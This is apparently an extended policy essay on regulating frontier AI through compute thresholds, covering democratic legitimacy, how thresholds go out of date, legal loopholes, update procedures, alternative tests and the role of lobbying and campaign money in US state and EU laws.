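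By that standard, Californians have too weak a claim to regulate frontier AI alone, but so do Americans as a whole and the EU. A company's directors have an even weaker claim, since they answer to shareholders. The duties in force also do outsiders little harm. When California makes a company publish a framework, someone in Ohio can read it too. A state ban on releasing a model would affect that person much more, by delaying a useful product or preventing a disaster. Goodin's argument therefore gives Congress a better claim than a state to set a red line for the country, but it is not a good reason for Congress to stop states from requiring information while Congress has no rule of its own.

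Because the trilogues were closed, it is unclear how far the European Parliament authorised the 10^25 threshold. Waldron argues that a large assembly earns its authority partly by arguing over a text, and there is little sign that members argued over this figure. Their vote on the whole Act is better evidence that they accepted the mechanism, including their veto over later figures, than that they chose the number. The same criticism applies to New York's second vote. The drafting of the Code of Practice was more open than either process, but Parliament never voted on the Code.

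Some democratic theorists would avoid these problems by asking ordinary citizens to decide. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Hélène Landemore argues that elections favour people who are ambitious, well connected and rather alike, and that an assembly chosen by lot would bring a wider range of experience to hard problems. Its members could spend weeks questioning experts without having to campaign. Such an assembly is well suited to deciding how much risk is acceptable, because the decision depends on value judgments that people can make once someone has explained the facts.

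Cristina Lafont replies in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that learning and debate change the members' minds, so their opinions may no longer resemble those of the public they were drawn from, which has not heard the same evidence. If the assembly decides, she argues, everyone else is being asked for "blind deference". Landemore has a partial answer, since she would also let citizens outside the assembly propose laws and call referendums.

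Lafont's objection is strong against an assembly that makes law but much weaker against one that advises, and she would use such assemblies to inform and challenge public debate. A state could ask a few hundred randomly chosen residents what chance they would accept of a new model causing a 50-death incident, and publish their answer and reasons before the legislature voted. Legislators could still reject the residents' answer, but the law could require a recorded vote to do so.

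## Whether legislated numbers keep pace with the technology

A fixed compute threshold goes out of date in two ways. Training budgets grow, so the threshold covers more and more models, including ordinary ones that legislators never meant to single out. Developers also learn to get the same abilities from less compute, so the threshold misses models as dangerous as those it once covered. Changing the number would reduce one problem but worsen the other, because a higher threshold covers fewer models of both kinds and a lower one covers more.

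Erben and colleagues point out that society adapts too, so an ability that was dangerous when it was new may become tolerable once people have repaired their software and built other defences. How the threshold should change therefore depends on its purpose. If regulators want an early look at the newest abilities, it should rise with the largest training runs. If they want to examine every model above a certain level of danger, it should fall as algorithms improve, unless defences improve just as quickly.

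### How many models exceed the thresholds

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reported that about 20 models exceeded the EU's 10^25 threshold at the end of 2024 and that no known model exceeded 10^26. Its data came from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the training compute of published models. By mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 and another 22 that might be. It estimated 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3 and gave a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. In July 2026, the law firm Crowell & Moring still counted "only a handful" of models above 10^26.

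These counts are rough because few companies publish their training compute. Epoch rates its estimates as high-precision for only 9 of the 33 models. For many of the others, it inferred compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the results were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated that Qwen2.5 72B took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU threshold, when the actual figure of 7.9 × 10^24 is below it. A regulator would struggle to use this method to prove under-reporting unless the model was far above the threshold.

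Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) first projects the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip performance and training time. It assumes that the training compute of other models will be distributed below that size roughly as it was from 2010 to 2024, with an adjustment for how many models will be close to it. It then projects how many notable models developers will publish each year and samples that many from this distribution.

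| Notable models above 10^26 | By 2027 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
| Investment booms and spreads to more developers | About 80 | 528 |

Forecasts for the EU's lower threshold are even less certain. Erben and colleagues estimated how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP on three dates up to August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to 2,007. The legal count could also be higher than Epoch's, which treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model heavily enough becomes the provider of a new one.

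Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If Epoch's middle forecast is right, even that threshold would catch about 30 models by the start of 2027, little more than a year after their study appeared. Some of those will be old models that companies have withdrawn, but the count would keep rising.

Having many models above the threshold is a bigger problem for the EU than for the American states. Each model in the EU's systemic-risk class needs its own evaluation, and the Commission needs staff who can check it. In California, New York and Illinois, a large developer writes one framework however many models it trains, and publishes a report on each model. If two hundred models exceeded 10^26 operations, developers would publish many more reports, but perhaps not many more companies would need a framework.

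### Thirty-two months of growth

The EU's negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023. The European Commission could start enforcing the rules attached to it on 2 August 2026, almost 32 months later, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Erben and colleagues found that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year, which compounds to a 40- to 73-fold increase over 32 months.

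Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, puts the growth rate for leading language models since 2020 at fivefold a year. Epoch AI gives a 90 per cent interval of fourfold to sixfold. The calculation is then:

growth over 32 months = 5^(32/12) ≈ 73, with a range of 40 to 119

To keep the position it had in 2023, the EU threshold would have had to rise to about 7 × 10^26.

The largest known training run has not grown that much. Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra on 6 December 2023, the day the final trilogue opened, and Epoch estimates that training it took 5 × 10^25 operations. The largest run Epoch knows of took about 5 × 10^26 and produced xAI's Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. That is a tenfold rise in 19 months, or a little over fourfold a year, which fits the trend. If the trend has continued since then, companies have not disclosed the runs that would show it.

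Training compute may grow more slowly in the future. Developers have been making their training runs about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects runs to reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. After that, annual growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster. The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI argues that once that share is large, growth in their compute will depend more closely on total chip production. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If training compute grew no faster than that, it would rise about 12-fold in the next 32 months instead of 73-fold, and a new threshold would last much longer than the first one did.

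### The same abilities from less compute

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, matching the performance of a model trained with 10^25 operations in December 2023 would take about 6 × 10^23 operations by August 2026, after four halvings in 32 months. The range of halving times gives between about 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 operations.

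By the same arithmetic, a model trained with just under 10^25 operations in August 2026 would perform like a December 2023 model trained with 1.6 × 10^26, about three times as much as Gemini 1.0 Ultra took. A 10^25 threshold meant to catch the most advanced models of 2023 would therefore miss models more capable than any of them. The estimate is an extrapolation, and Erben and colleagues warn that nobody can afford to measure algorithmic progress properly on the largest models. Still, it would have to be wrong by a wide margin for that conclusion to fail.

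DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is a real example of this effect. It is built on V3, which uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations for V3's initial training. If the later training made up about 20 per cent of the total, as Erben and colleagues estimate, the whole model took about 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half the EU threshold and a twenty-fifth of the American one. DeepSeek reported that R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics, coding and reasoning. Epoch thinks that o1 probably took more than 10^25 operations and that OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, took less.

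The best argument for a high threshold is that none of these small models was the first to reach a dangerous ability. New abilities still tend to appear first in the largest models, where a regulator can study them before they spread, but the time for doing so may be short. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the hacking ability that the best closed models had shown six to seven months earlier. Anyone can download and run GLM-5.3, so Z.ai cannot withdraw it. If that lag is typical, a government has about half a year between learning of an ability and its appearance in models that cannot be withdrawn.

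### Which computation the laws count

Better algorithms reduce the compute a developer needs. Other techniques move computation to places where the law may not count it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the savings from four of these techniques, but caution that the experiments they rely on were not designed to measure those savings.

In one study, fine-tuning improved general performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2 per cent, once it used 14.4 per cent as much compute as the original training. The researchers therefore proposed that American rules should count fine-tuning that uses more than 15 per cent of the original compute. Their figure predates most of the heavy reinforcement learning now used to train reasoning models, which probably improves performance more per operation.

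Building a new model from an existing one, for instance by distillation, can reduce the compute needed by up to about 90 per cent, so a developer could reproduce the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations using about 10^25. Model expansion, in which a developer adds parameters to a trained model and continues training, saves 20 to 76 per cent. With a 76 per cent saving, a model that would have taken 2 × 10^26 operations from scratch takes about 5 × 10^25.

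Letting a finished model compute for longer before it answers reduces the need for training compute the most. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can replace about 99 per cent of the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations could, within limits, answer like one trained with 10^26. The user pays for the extra compute with every question, which makes this a poor way to serve millions of people, but someone planning a single cyberattack might find it worth the money.

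| Computation | EU AI Act | California, New York and Illinois | Biden's 2023 order (revoked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Unclear |
| Writing training text with another model | Counted, according to the explanatory text | No rule | No rule |
| Training the larger model from which a developer distills a smaller one | Unclear | Not counted | Unclear |
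| Answering users' questions | Not counted | Not counted | Not counted |

The state laws therefore deal well with reinforcement learning, which was the most obvious gap in Biden's order, but badly with distillation. No law tries to count the compute a model uses to answer questions, and it is hard to see how one could, because two users of the same model may use very different amounts of compute on a question and the developer cannot know the highest amount in advance.

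*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) identifies a related problem in the AI Act's wording. The Act regulates "models", while the risk may increasingly come from systems and agents that combine a model with tools and extra computation. Caputo argues that the Act's phrase about the "cumulative" compute used for training would have to be stretched a long way to cover abilities that a model gains in use. He wrote when many people thought that larger training runs no longer brought worthwhile gains. Grok 4 came out later that year with the largest training run known at that point, so compute is still useful as a signal, but his point about the wording still holds.

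### How long it takes to change a number

Lawmakers have provided several ways to update a threshold, of which South Korea's is the simplest. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the life of an AI system if its training compute reaches a certain level. The National Assembly left that level to a presidential decree, and the science ministry's 2025 draft proposed 10^26. To change it, the ministry drafts an amendment and publishes it for comment, the cabinet approves it, and the president issues it. The Assembly does not vote on the figure and would have to amend the Act to impose a different one.

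The times in this table are estimates that assume nobody obstructs the change. The last column shows how much the largest training runs would grow over the same period at fivefold a year.

| Procedure | Main steps | Shortest realistic time | Growth meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea: presidential decree | Ministry drafts, public comments, cabinet approves, president issues | 4 months | 1.7 times |
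| EU: delegated act | Commission consults experts and adopts, Parliament and Council have three months to object | 5 months | 2 times |
| SB 1047 (vetoed): agency regulation | Agency drafts, public comments, board approves | 6 months | 2.2 times |
| S. 2938 (not enacted): approval by Congress | Energy Secretary proposes, both houses pass a resolution, president signs | 6 months, with no deadline | 2.2 times |
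| SB 53: advice, then a new statute | Department reports, both houses pass a bill, governor signs, law starts the next January | 12 months after the report | 5 times |

Two of these could go faster. The EU's three months end early if Parliament and the Council both tell the Commission they will not object. In California, an urgency bill passed by two-thirds of each house can take effect as soon as the governor signs it. The process under S. 2938 could be much slower, because the bill would not require either house to vote.

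All these procedures except California's ordinary one could in theory keep thresholds within a factor of about two of the largest training runs, but officials and legislators have hardly used them. The EU's threshold was unchanged at the end of July 2026. California, New York and Illinois still have the thresholds their legislatures first enacted. Biden's executive order kept its threshold of 10^26 until Trump revoked it. The thresholds that did change did so while negotiators were still drafting the law, as when the EU's dropped from 10^26 to 10^25.

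The EU's experience suggests that the slow part of updating a threshold is deciding to start. Erben and colleagues published their advice in October 2025, and by the end of July 2026 nine months had passed, almost twice as long as a delegated act needs. An internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi reported in April that the Commission still had not committed to a change. Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the Act provides for updates but gives no formula for them.

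### Thresholds that move by themselves

A legislature could avoid that delay by writing the formula into the law. The simplest version multiplies the threshold by a fixed amount each year, much as tax laws adjust for inflation. This rule would be easy for legislatures to write and for courts to apply. But the multiplier would be a forecast, and a small error in it can leave the law covering nobody within three years. Suppose the EU had started with 10^25 in December 2023 and raised the threshold fivefold a year. By August 2026 it would have been about 7 × 10^26, above every training run that Epoch knows of, and the law might have covered nobody. With fourfold growth it would have been 4 × 10^26, and only Grok-3 and Grok 4 would certainly have been large enough.

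One option in Erben and colleagues' study avoids this error by setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. With Grok 4 as the largest, the threshold would be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Of the 33 models on Epoch's mid-2025 list, 25 have a numerical compute estimate, and six of those reach that level. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest has been fairly stable. Epoch projects 11 such models a year by 2030 if past trends continue, compared with a total of 235 models above a fixed threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

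A relative threshold would be harder for a court to apply, because a company's duties would depend on how much compute its largest competitor had used, which the competitor may keep secret. The legislature could have an agency publish the figure every year, but the agency would need the power to demand it from companies. Erben and colleagues suggest using the general trend among leading models so that no single company can move the threshold. Either way, a relative threshold would keep the law from covering too many models, but it would miss more of the dangerous ones, because even models that were as dangerous as before would leave the class as the largest ones grew.

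The frontier can also be defined by performance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for general-purpose systems that perform at least as well as the best ones did a year earlier. This definition would have included R1 despite its small training run. A legislature could write it in one sentence, but a court would need to know which tests measure performance and how to compare a model that leads in coding with one that leads in biology. A company that faces a fine should be able to work out beforehand whether the law applies to it, and it could not do so reliably under this definition.

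### Revenue and spending

Legislatures already write revenue tests, and courts know how to read audited accounts. A test based on money also goes out of date more slowly than one based on compute. According to Epoch, the cost of the largest training runs grows 3.5-fold a year. Over 32 months, that is a 28-fold increase, compared with 73-fold for compute. The $100 million test in SB 1047 would still have fallen far behind the largest budgets, but more slowly than the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

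Tests based on a company's revenue or its spending on AI research are better at sparing small firms than at identifying dangerous models. Neither would cover a small company that distilled a dangerous model cheaply. Research spending is a better sign of ambition than revenue is, and the FRONTIER Act combines the two. But companies have some freedom in what they record as research, so a legislature would have to define the term or borrow a definition from tax law.

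### Regulating companies instead of models

A law could place its duties on a whole company, as banking law does, and require it to manage the risks of everything it builds. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing companies this way because the danger depends on the computers a model runs on, who can access them and how the company makes decisions, as well as on the finished model. A model can also do harm before anyone outside the company has used it. If the law covered the whole company, nobody would have to decide whether an updated model is a new one or how to add up the compute in a merged one, and a small distilled model would fall under the same duties as the large model it came from.

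The state laws already focus partly on developers rather than individual models, since they require frameworks from developers and California's must address internal use. A legislature could go further by extending the duties to all of a large developer's models, whatever their size. It would still need a test for which companies to cover, and that test would also become outdated. But a mistake would matter less, because leading developers are far fewer than models, and the group of leading developers rarely changes from one month to the next.

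Courts could easily tell whether a company was covered, but would find it harder to decide whether it had managed its risks well enough. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose professional auditors and four levels of assurance. They recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers and say the two highest are not yet feasible. A statute could require the second level now and let an agency raise the requirement later. These rules would not apply to a new company that built a dangerous model before it met the test for coverage.

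### Testing what models can do

Tests of dangerous abilities don't favour one way of building AI over another. They would apply equally to a huge model, a distilled copy and a small model that uses a lot of compute to answer each question. CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, a think-tank paper, criticises the AI Act's compute threshold for lacking this neutrality, because it may lock in particular technologies and business models while failing to capture the real level of risk.

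Writing a benchmark into a statute is difficult because benchmarks become outdated faster than compute thresholds. Once most models score close to full marks, a benchmark no longer distinguishes dangerous models from ordinary ones. California's legislature deleted a clause from SB 1047 that compared new models with the best models of 2024 on common benchmarks. The clause would have had this problem as soon as those benchmarks became easy.

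*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a comment filed in the German parliament's lobby register, argues that benchmarks give too little legal certainty to rely on fully, because models master them, developers replace them and no standard method exists. It therefore supports compute thresholds for now but asks for an optional capability test. Such a test would help a company whose large model turned out to be harmless, but it would not catch a dangerous small model, because its developer would have no reason to choose the test.

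A legislature could instead name a dangerous ability in the statute and let an agency choose and update the tests that count as evidence of it. The law might cover any model that "substantially helps an untrained person make a biological weapon". Courts handle clauses like this in product safety and medicine, where they hear experts on both sides and check whether the agency followed its own method. Test results would come only after a model is trained, so a compute threshold would still be useful for deciding which developers must tell the agency their plans.

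The AI Act already allows something close to this combination, because it lets the Commission add individual models that fall below the threshold. The Commission would need that power more if it raised the threshold to 10^26. Yet the internal note that made the threshold a priority for 2026 listed work on the criteria for systemic risk among the tasks to postpone.

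## Lobbying, money and public opinion

Nearly every change to a compute threshold so far came while legislators were still drafting the law, which is also when companies and campaigners lobby hardest. The timing proves little about whether legislators gave in to pressure, because lobbyists often make good arguments and may have persuaded them. Showing that lobbying changed a threshold would require evidence that legislators would have ignored the same argument from someone without a company's money or contacts.

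### The traces that influence leaves

Companies can influence a law through access to legislators, through information, through campaign money and by threatening to leave. Each leaves different evidence.

Most of the evidence about access comes from lobbying registers. American companies must report each quarter how much they spent lobbying the federal government and which bills they discussed. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. But such a total covers every subject the company raised, and the filings don't include what it asked for. The EU's register lists yearly spending only in broad ranges. So even with complete totals for Washington, Sacramento, Albany and Brussels, we couldn't tell who wanted SB 53's revenue test raised from $100 million to $500 million.

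The information companies give legislators leaves a better record than other kinds of influence, because position papers and committee testimony contain the argument itself. It is also the hardest kind of influence to separate from honest advice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to experts, and that the dominant technology companies that supply this expertise "are not disinterested". Compute thresholds are a clear example because developers know how much compute their models used and seldom publish it. A company can mislead legislators even with accurate figures by choosing which ones to share.

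Public filings record campaign donations, with large gaps where donors give through nonprofit groups, but a donation can almost never be tied to a specific clause in a bill. A company's threat to leave is easier to check, because the company either leaves or stays. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. Such threats carry less weight against New York's law, which covers models deployed in the state regardless of where they were trained. A company could not avoid the law by moving its head office and would have to give up its customers in the state.

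The most convincing evidence that lobbying changed a threshold would combine a recorded request, a later change that closely matches it, and no other good reason for the change. Ideally, a similar legislature would also have heard the same argument without the same pressure and decided differently. No threshold change so far meets all of these conditions.

### What research on influence has found

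The best-known statistical study of influence in American politics is by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). They took 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a policy change, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, and recorded which side interest groups took.

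The preferences of average citizens, the affluent and interest groups each predicted government policy when considered separately. When Gilens and Page put all three into one model, the coefficient for average citizens, which measures how strongly their support was associated with policy change, fell from 0.64 to 0.03. The coefficients for the affluent and for interest groups barely changed, ending at 0.76 and 0.56. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence on policy.

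Bashir (2015) replied that the method was bad at telling the two income groups apart because they mostly wanted the same things, with a correlation of 0.78 between their preferences (1 would be perfect). He generated artificial data with the same structure, in which average citizens had a true coefficient of about 0.4, and the method still gave an estimate of roughly zero in more than a fifth of the trials. He also found that when at least 80 per cent of middle-income Americans wanted a change, it happened 47 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the affluent.

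In another reply, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017) found that majorities of affluent and average people disagreed on only 185 of the questions, and that the affluent got their way on 53 per cent of those. Enns (2015) pointed out that because the groups usually agree, a government that followed only the affluent would still do what average people wanted in most cases. This makes the outcomes somewhat less worrying, but average people would still have no power when the groups disagreed.

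These replies weaken the claim that ordinary voters have no influence. They weaken the finding about interest groups much less, and that finding matters more for a technical law. However, the whole model explains only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes, so support from organised groups improves a proposal's chances but usually doesn't decide whether it is adopted. The study also covered only proposals prominent enough for a pollster to ask about, which excludes details such as whether a law should cover a distilled model that cost $5 million. Organised groups probably have more influence over such details, because few other people follow them.

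Research on AI companies' influence on policy has relied on interviews and news reports. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve an industry's interests instead of the public's. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 named advocacy, 10 named academic capture, meaning influence over the researchers policymakers rely on, and nine named the management of information. These counts reflect the experts' concerns, and a channel that many named may not often work. The interviews also predate the large AI campaign groups.

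Researchers at Edinburgh and three other universities searched news articles published around major AI events for methods that other industries have used. They identified 27 established patterns of corporate capture and compared AI companies' techniques to those of tobacco, drug and oil companies, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. News articles are good for finding such methods but poor for measuring how often they succeed, because attempts that fail quietly are seldom reported.

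Agenda-setting is the form of influence that a study of amendments is most likely to miss. If companies persuade legislators early on that a law should be about transparency, they don't have to get a ban removed later. None of the versions of SB 53 published in 2025 contained a ban.

### Twelve changes and who asked for them

The table lists the main changes to coverage, or to who controls it, in the bills discussed so far. The last column gives the best reason, other than pressure, for each change.

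| Change | Who asked, on the record | Effect on coverage | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2023: compute figure cut from 10^26 to 10^25 | Nobody named | Wider | 10^26 would have missed the leading models of the day |
| EU, 2023: number of users no longer puts a model in the top tier | Google | Narrower | Popularity is a poor sign of dangerous abilities |
| SB 1047, 2024: clause on models of similar performance deleted | Nobody named | Narrower | Developers could not predict test scores before training |
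| SB 1047, 2024: $100 million cost test added | Nobody named | Narrower | Spared small developers |
| RAISE bill, 2025: $5 million minimum added for distilled models | Nobody named | Narrower | Spared cheap experiments |
| SB 53, July 2025: $100 million revenue test added | Assembly committee, with a figure from Anthropic | Narrower, for the fullest duties | Spared start-ups |
| SB 53, September 2025: revenue test raised to $500 million | Nobody named | Narrower, for the fullest duties | None recorded |
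| SB 53, September 2025: Attorney General loses power over the definition | Chamber of Commerce coalition | No immediate effect | The power came with no duty to review evidence |
| RAISE Act, 2026: revenue replaces spending on compute | Governor Hochul, reportedly | Narrower, for the fullest duties | Matched California |
| RAISE Act, 2026: $100 million cost test dropped | Governor Hochul, reportedly | Wider, for basic duties | Matched California |
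| RAISE Act, 2026: clause on distilled models dropped | Governor Hochul, reportedly | Narrower | Matched California |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026: $50 million revenue test for basic duties dropped | Nobody named | Wider, for basic duties | Small companies can train large models too |

Eight of the twelve changes narrowed coverage and three widened it. This is weak evidence of lobbying, even though a company that wanted fewer duties would have welcomed most of the changes. Sponsors often make a first draft too broad because they expect to give something up, so a legislature might narrow its bills more often than it widened them even if no company had contacted it.

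The innocent explanation fits several rows of the table well. The Chamber of Commerce coalition, for example, lobbied openly against the Attorney General's power, and part of its argument was sound.

Some changes appear to have gone further than the criticism required. California's legislators deleted the clause in SB 1047 that depended on predicting test scores, without replacing it. They could have solved the prediction problem by letting the agency add individual models once their abilities were known, as the European Commission can. SB 53's increase from $100 million to $500 million is even harder to justify by the committee's concern for start-ups, which the lower figure already addressed. New York's $5 million minimum had already exempted cheap distillation experiments, but the final act has no rule on distilled models.

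These changes are the most likely to be explained better by pressure than by argument. The committee's statement that the September amendments to SB 53 were meant to address opposition concerns supports this. But the statement covers the amendments as a whole, and nobody has published a request for the $500 million figure.

A third explanation is bargaining. A sponsor who needs a governor's signature may agree to narrow a bill's coverage without believing the critics or owing anything to a company. Wiener had already lost one bill to a veto when he wrote SB 53, and Bores faced a reported veto threat. All three of New York's changes in 2026 followed from that threat. Lobbying could still have influenced the governor, but the sponsor would have had the same reasons to agree.

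Lobbying does not explain the EU's two most important decisions well. Negotiators lowered the compute threshold while industry was opposing any threshold at all, and the Commission then left it at 10^25 even though its own research service published advice to raise it. Companies whose models fall between 10^25 and 10^26 would have gained from that increase, so if industry controlled the number, it would presumably have been raised by now.

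### Two networks of campaign money

The contest moved into elections in August 2025, when Leading the Future launched. It is a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network favors light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. According to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million. A rival network, Public First, launched some months later to support stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network.

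Both networks followed the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 model, which Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who favour regulation and rewarding allies in both parties. If legislators change their votes to avoid becoming a target, the threat can work without any spending and so leave almost no evidence.

Estimates of the total differ. Gage counts $72.3 million spent on federal candidates by 6 November 2026, with $27.9 million from groups that want light regulation and $44.4 million from those that want more safety rules or oppose the industry's power. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites another tracker's total of $79 million across 68 seats. In *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), Campaign Legal Center, a group that campaigns for limits on political money, counts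 over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits. This figure is larger because it includes everything donors gave, whether or not the groups spent it on candidates. According to Sledge, for instance, Anthropic barred Public First's nonprofit from using the company's gift on elections. Such money can pay for other kinds of advocacy, which leave less of a public record.

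The safety side therefore outspent its opponents, though much of the money on both sides came from AI companies or people who own stakes in them. Anthropic would have to follow the rules it supports, which makes its position more credible than a demand to regulate only its competitors. It may still prefer rules that it can meet more cheaply than its rivals can.

### The sponsor as a target

Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York Assembly, and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, announced campaigns for Congress in the same week in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City, and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge gives a slightly lower combined total of $21.3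 million, which was over 40 per cent of everything the two networks spent on primaries.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly (CBS News, *Assemblyman Micah Lasher wins crowded Democratic House primary in NY-12*, 2026). The industry's network had attacked Bores, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not give the network an opponent of regulation. No one can tell from one race whether the attacks made Bores lose, since he also had nearly twice as much outside money behind him.

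The result came too late to affect the RAISE Act, which the legislature had finished amending in March. The threat could have influenced the bill, since Leading the Future declared its opposition to Bores in November 2025, a month before he and Governor Hochul agreed on the rewrite. But according to accounts of those talks, Hochul wanted California's text and Bores tried to keep parts of his own, so pressure on Bores is a poor explanation for the changes. Any effect the money had on Hochul, or on legislators who might have resisted the amendment, is unknown.

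Wiener won his House seat in November with Public First's support. The two best-known sponsors of compute thresholds therefore had opposite results, which makes either race weak evidence of what voters think of their laws.

### The November results

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Leading the Future's largest general-election expense was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Gage lists two other competitive races that the network entered and lost, while Hashim (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) counts South Carolina as the only competitive one. Public First's Democratic candidates won, and most of its Republican candidates lost. Two other groups that oppose the industry's political power targeted 11 candidates, all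 of whom lost.

Most of those 11 were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans, so, as Gage warns, the effect of the money is hard to separate from the national swing. Win rates can also overstate a group's influence. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) examined the cryptocurrency network Fairshake, which claimed success in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races where its candidate was the clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Spending small sums on safe candidates makes a group look powerful, and that reputation is much of what it offers its donors.

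Money may also influence AI policy through the votes of people who are not voting on AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) analysed more than 300 online video campaigns. One ad praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and another praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Voters persuaded by these ads were not expressing a view on how to regulate AI.

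Observers disagree about how much AI mattered to the result. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democratic victories partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology. Hashim thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This gives the first view only limited support, because the question asked about AI and data centres together, and a voter can call something a major factor without having changed sides because of it.

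For compute thresholds in Congress, the more important effect may be on legislators, whom Hashim expects to worry less about industry groups after such poor results. He predicts that Congress will pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing, government approval of the most powerful models and less preemption of state law. President Trump would still have to sign it. A stronger bill could also keep the 10^26 threshold and attach heavier duties to it.

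### What polls can tell a legislature

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* reports that 26 per cent of US voters have positive feelings about AI and 46 per cent have negative ones. But people who dislike a technology may not support a particular law, so polls that offer respondents a trade-off are more useful.

In spring 2025, Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty per cent of respondents chose the rules and 9 per cent chose speed. This is good evidence that legislators who add safety duties are not defying the public. It is weaker evidence of support for any specific duty, because the question combined safety with data security, and many respondents may have been thinking of their personal information.

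Opposition to data centres is a separate issue. Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building one in their area, mostly out of concern for the environment and quality of life. In November, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. A person who votes against a nearby data centre because of noise may have no opinion on whether its owner should publish a plan for preventing biological attacks.

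Polls can't measure which compute threshold the public prefers, because hardly anyone has a preference. Someone who has never heard of a floating-point operation could pick 10^25 or 10^26 from a list, but the choice would depend on how the pollster described the two. Polls on SB 1047 had this problem even though they didn't ask about compute. Supporters and opponents of the bill described it to respondents in very different terms and got opposite results.

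Even a well-informed survey respondent could not choose between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations without further facts. Someone who wants the government to examine any model that could help make a weapon should favour 10^25 if models trained with that much compute can help make one, and 10^26 if they cannot. Their answer should change as algorithms improve, even if their values stay the same.

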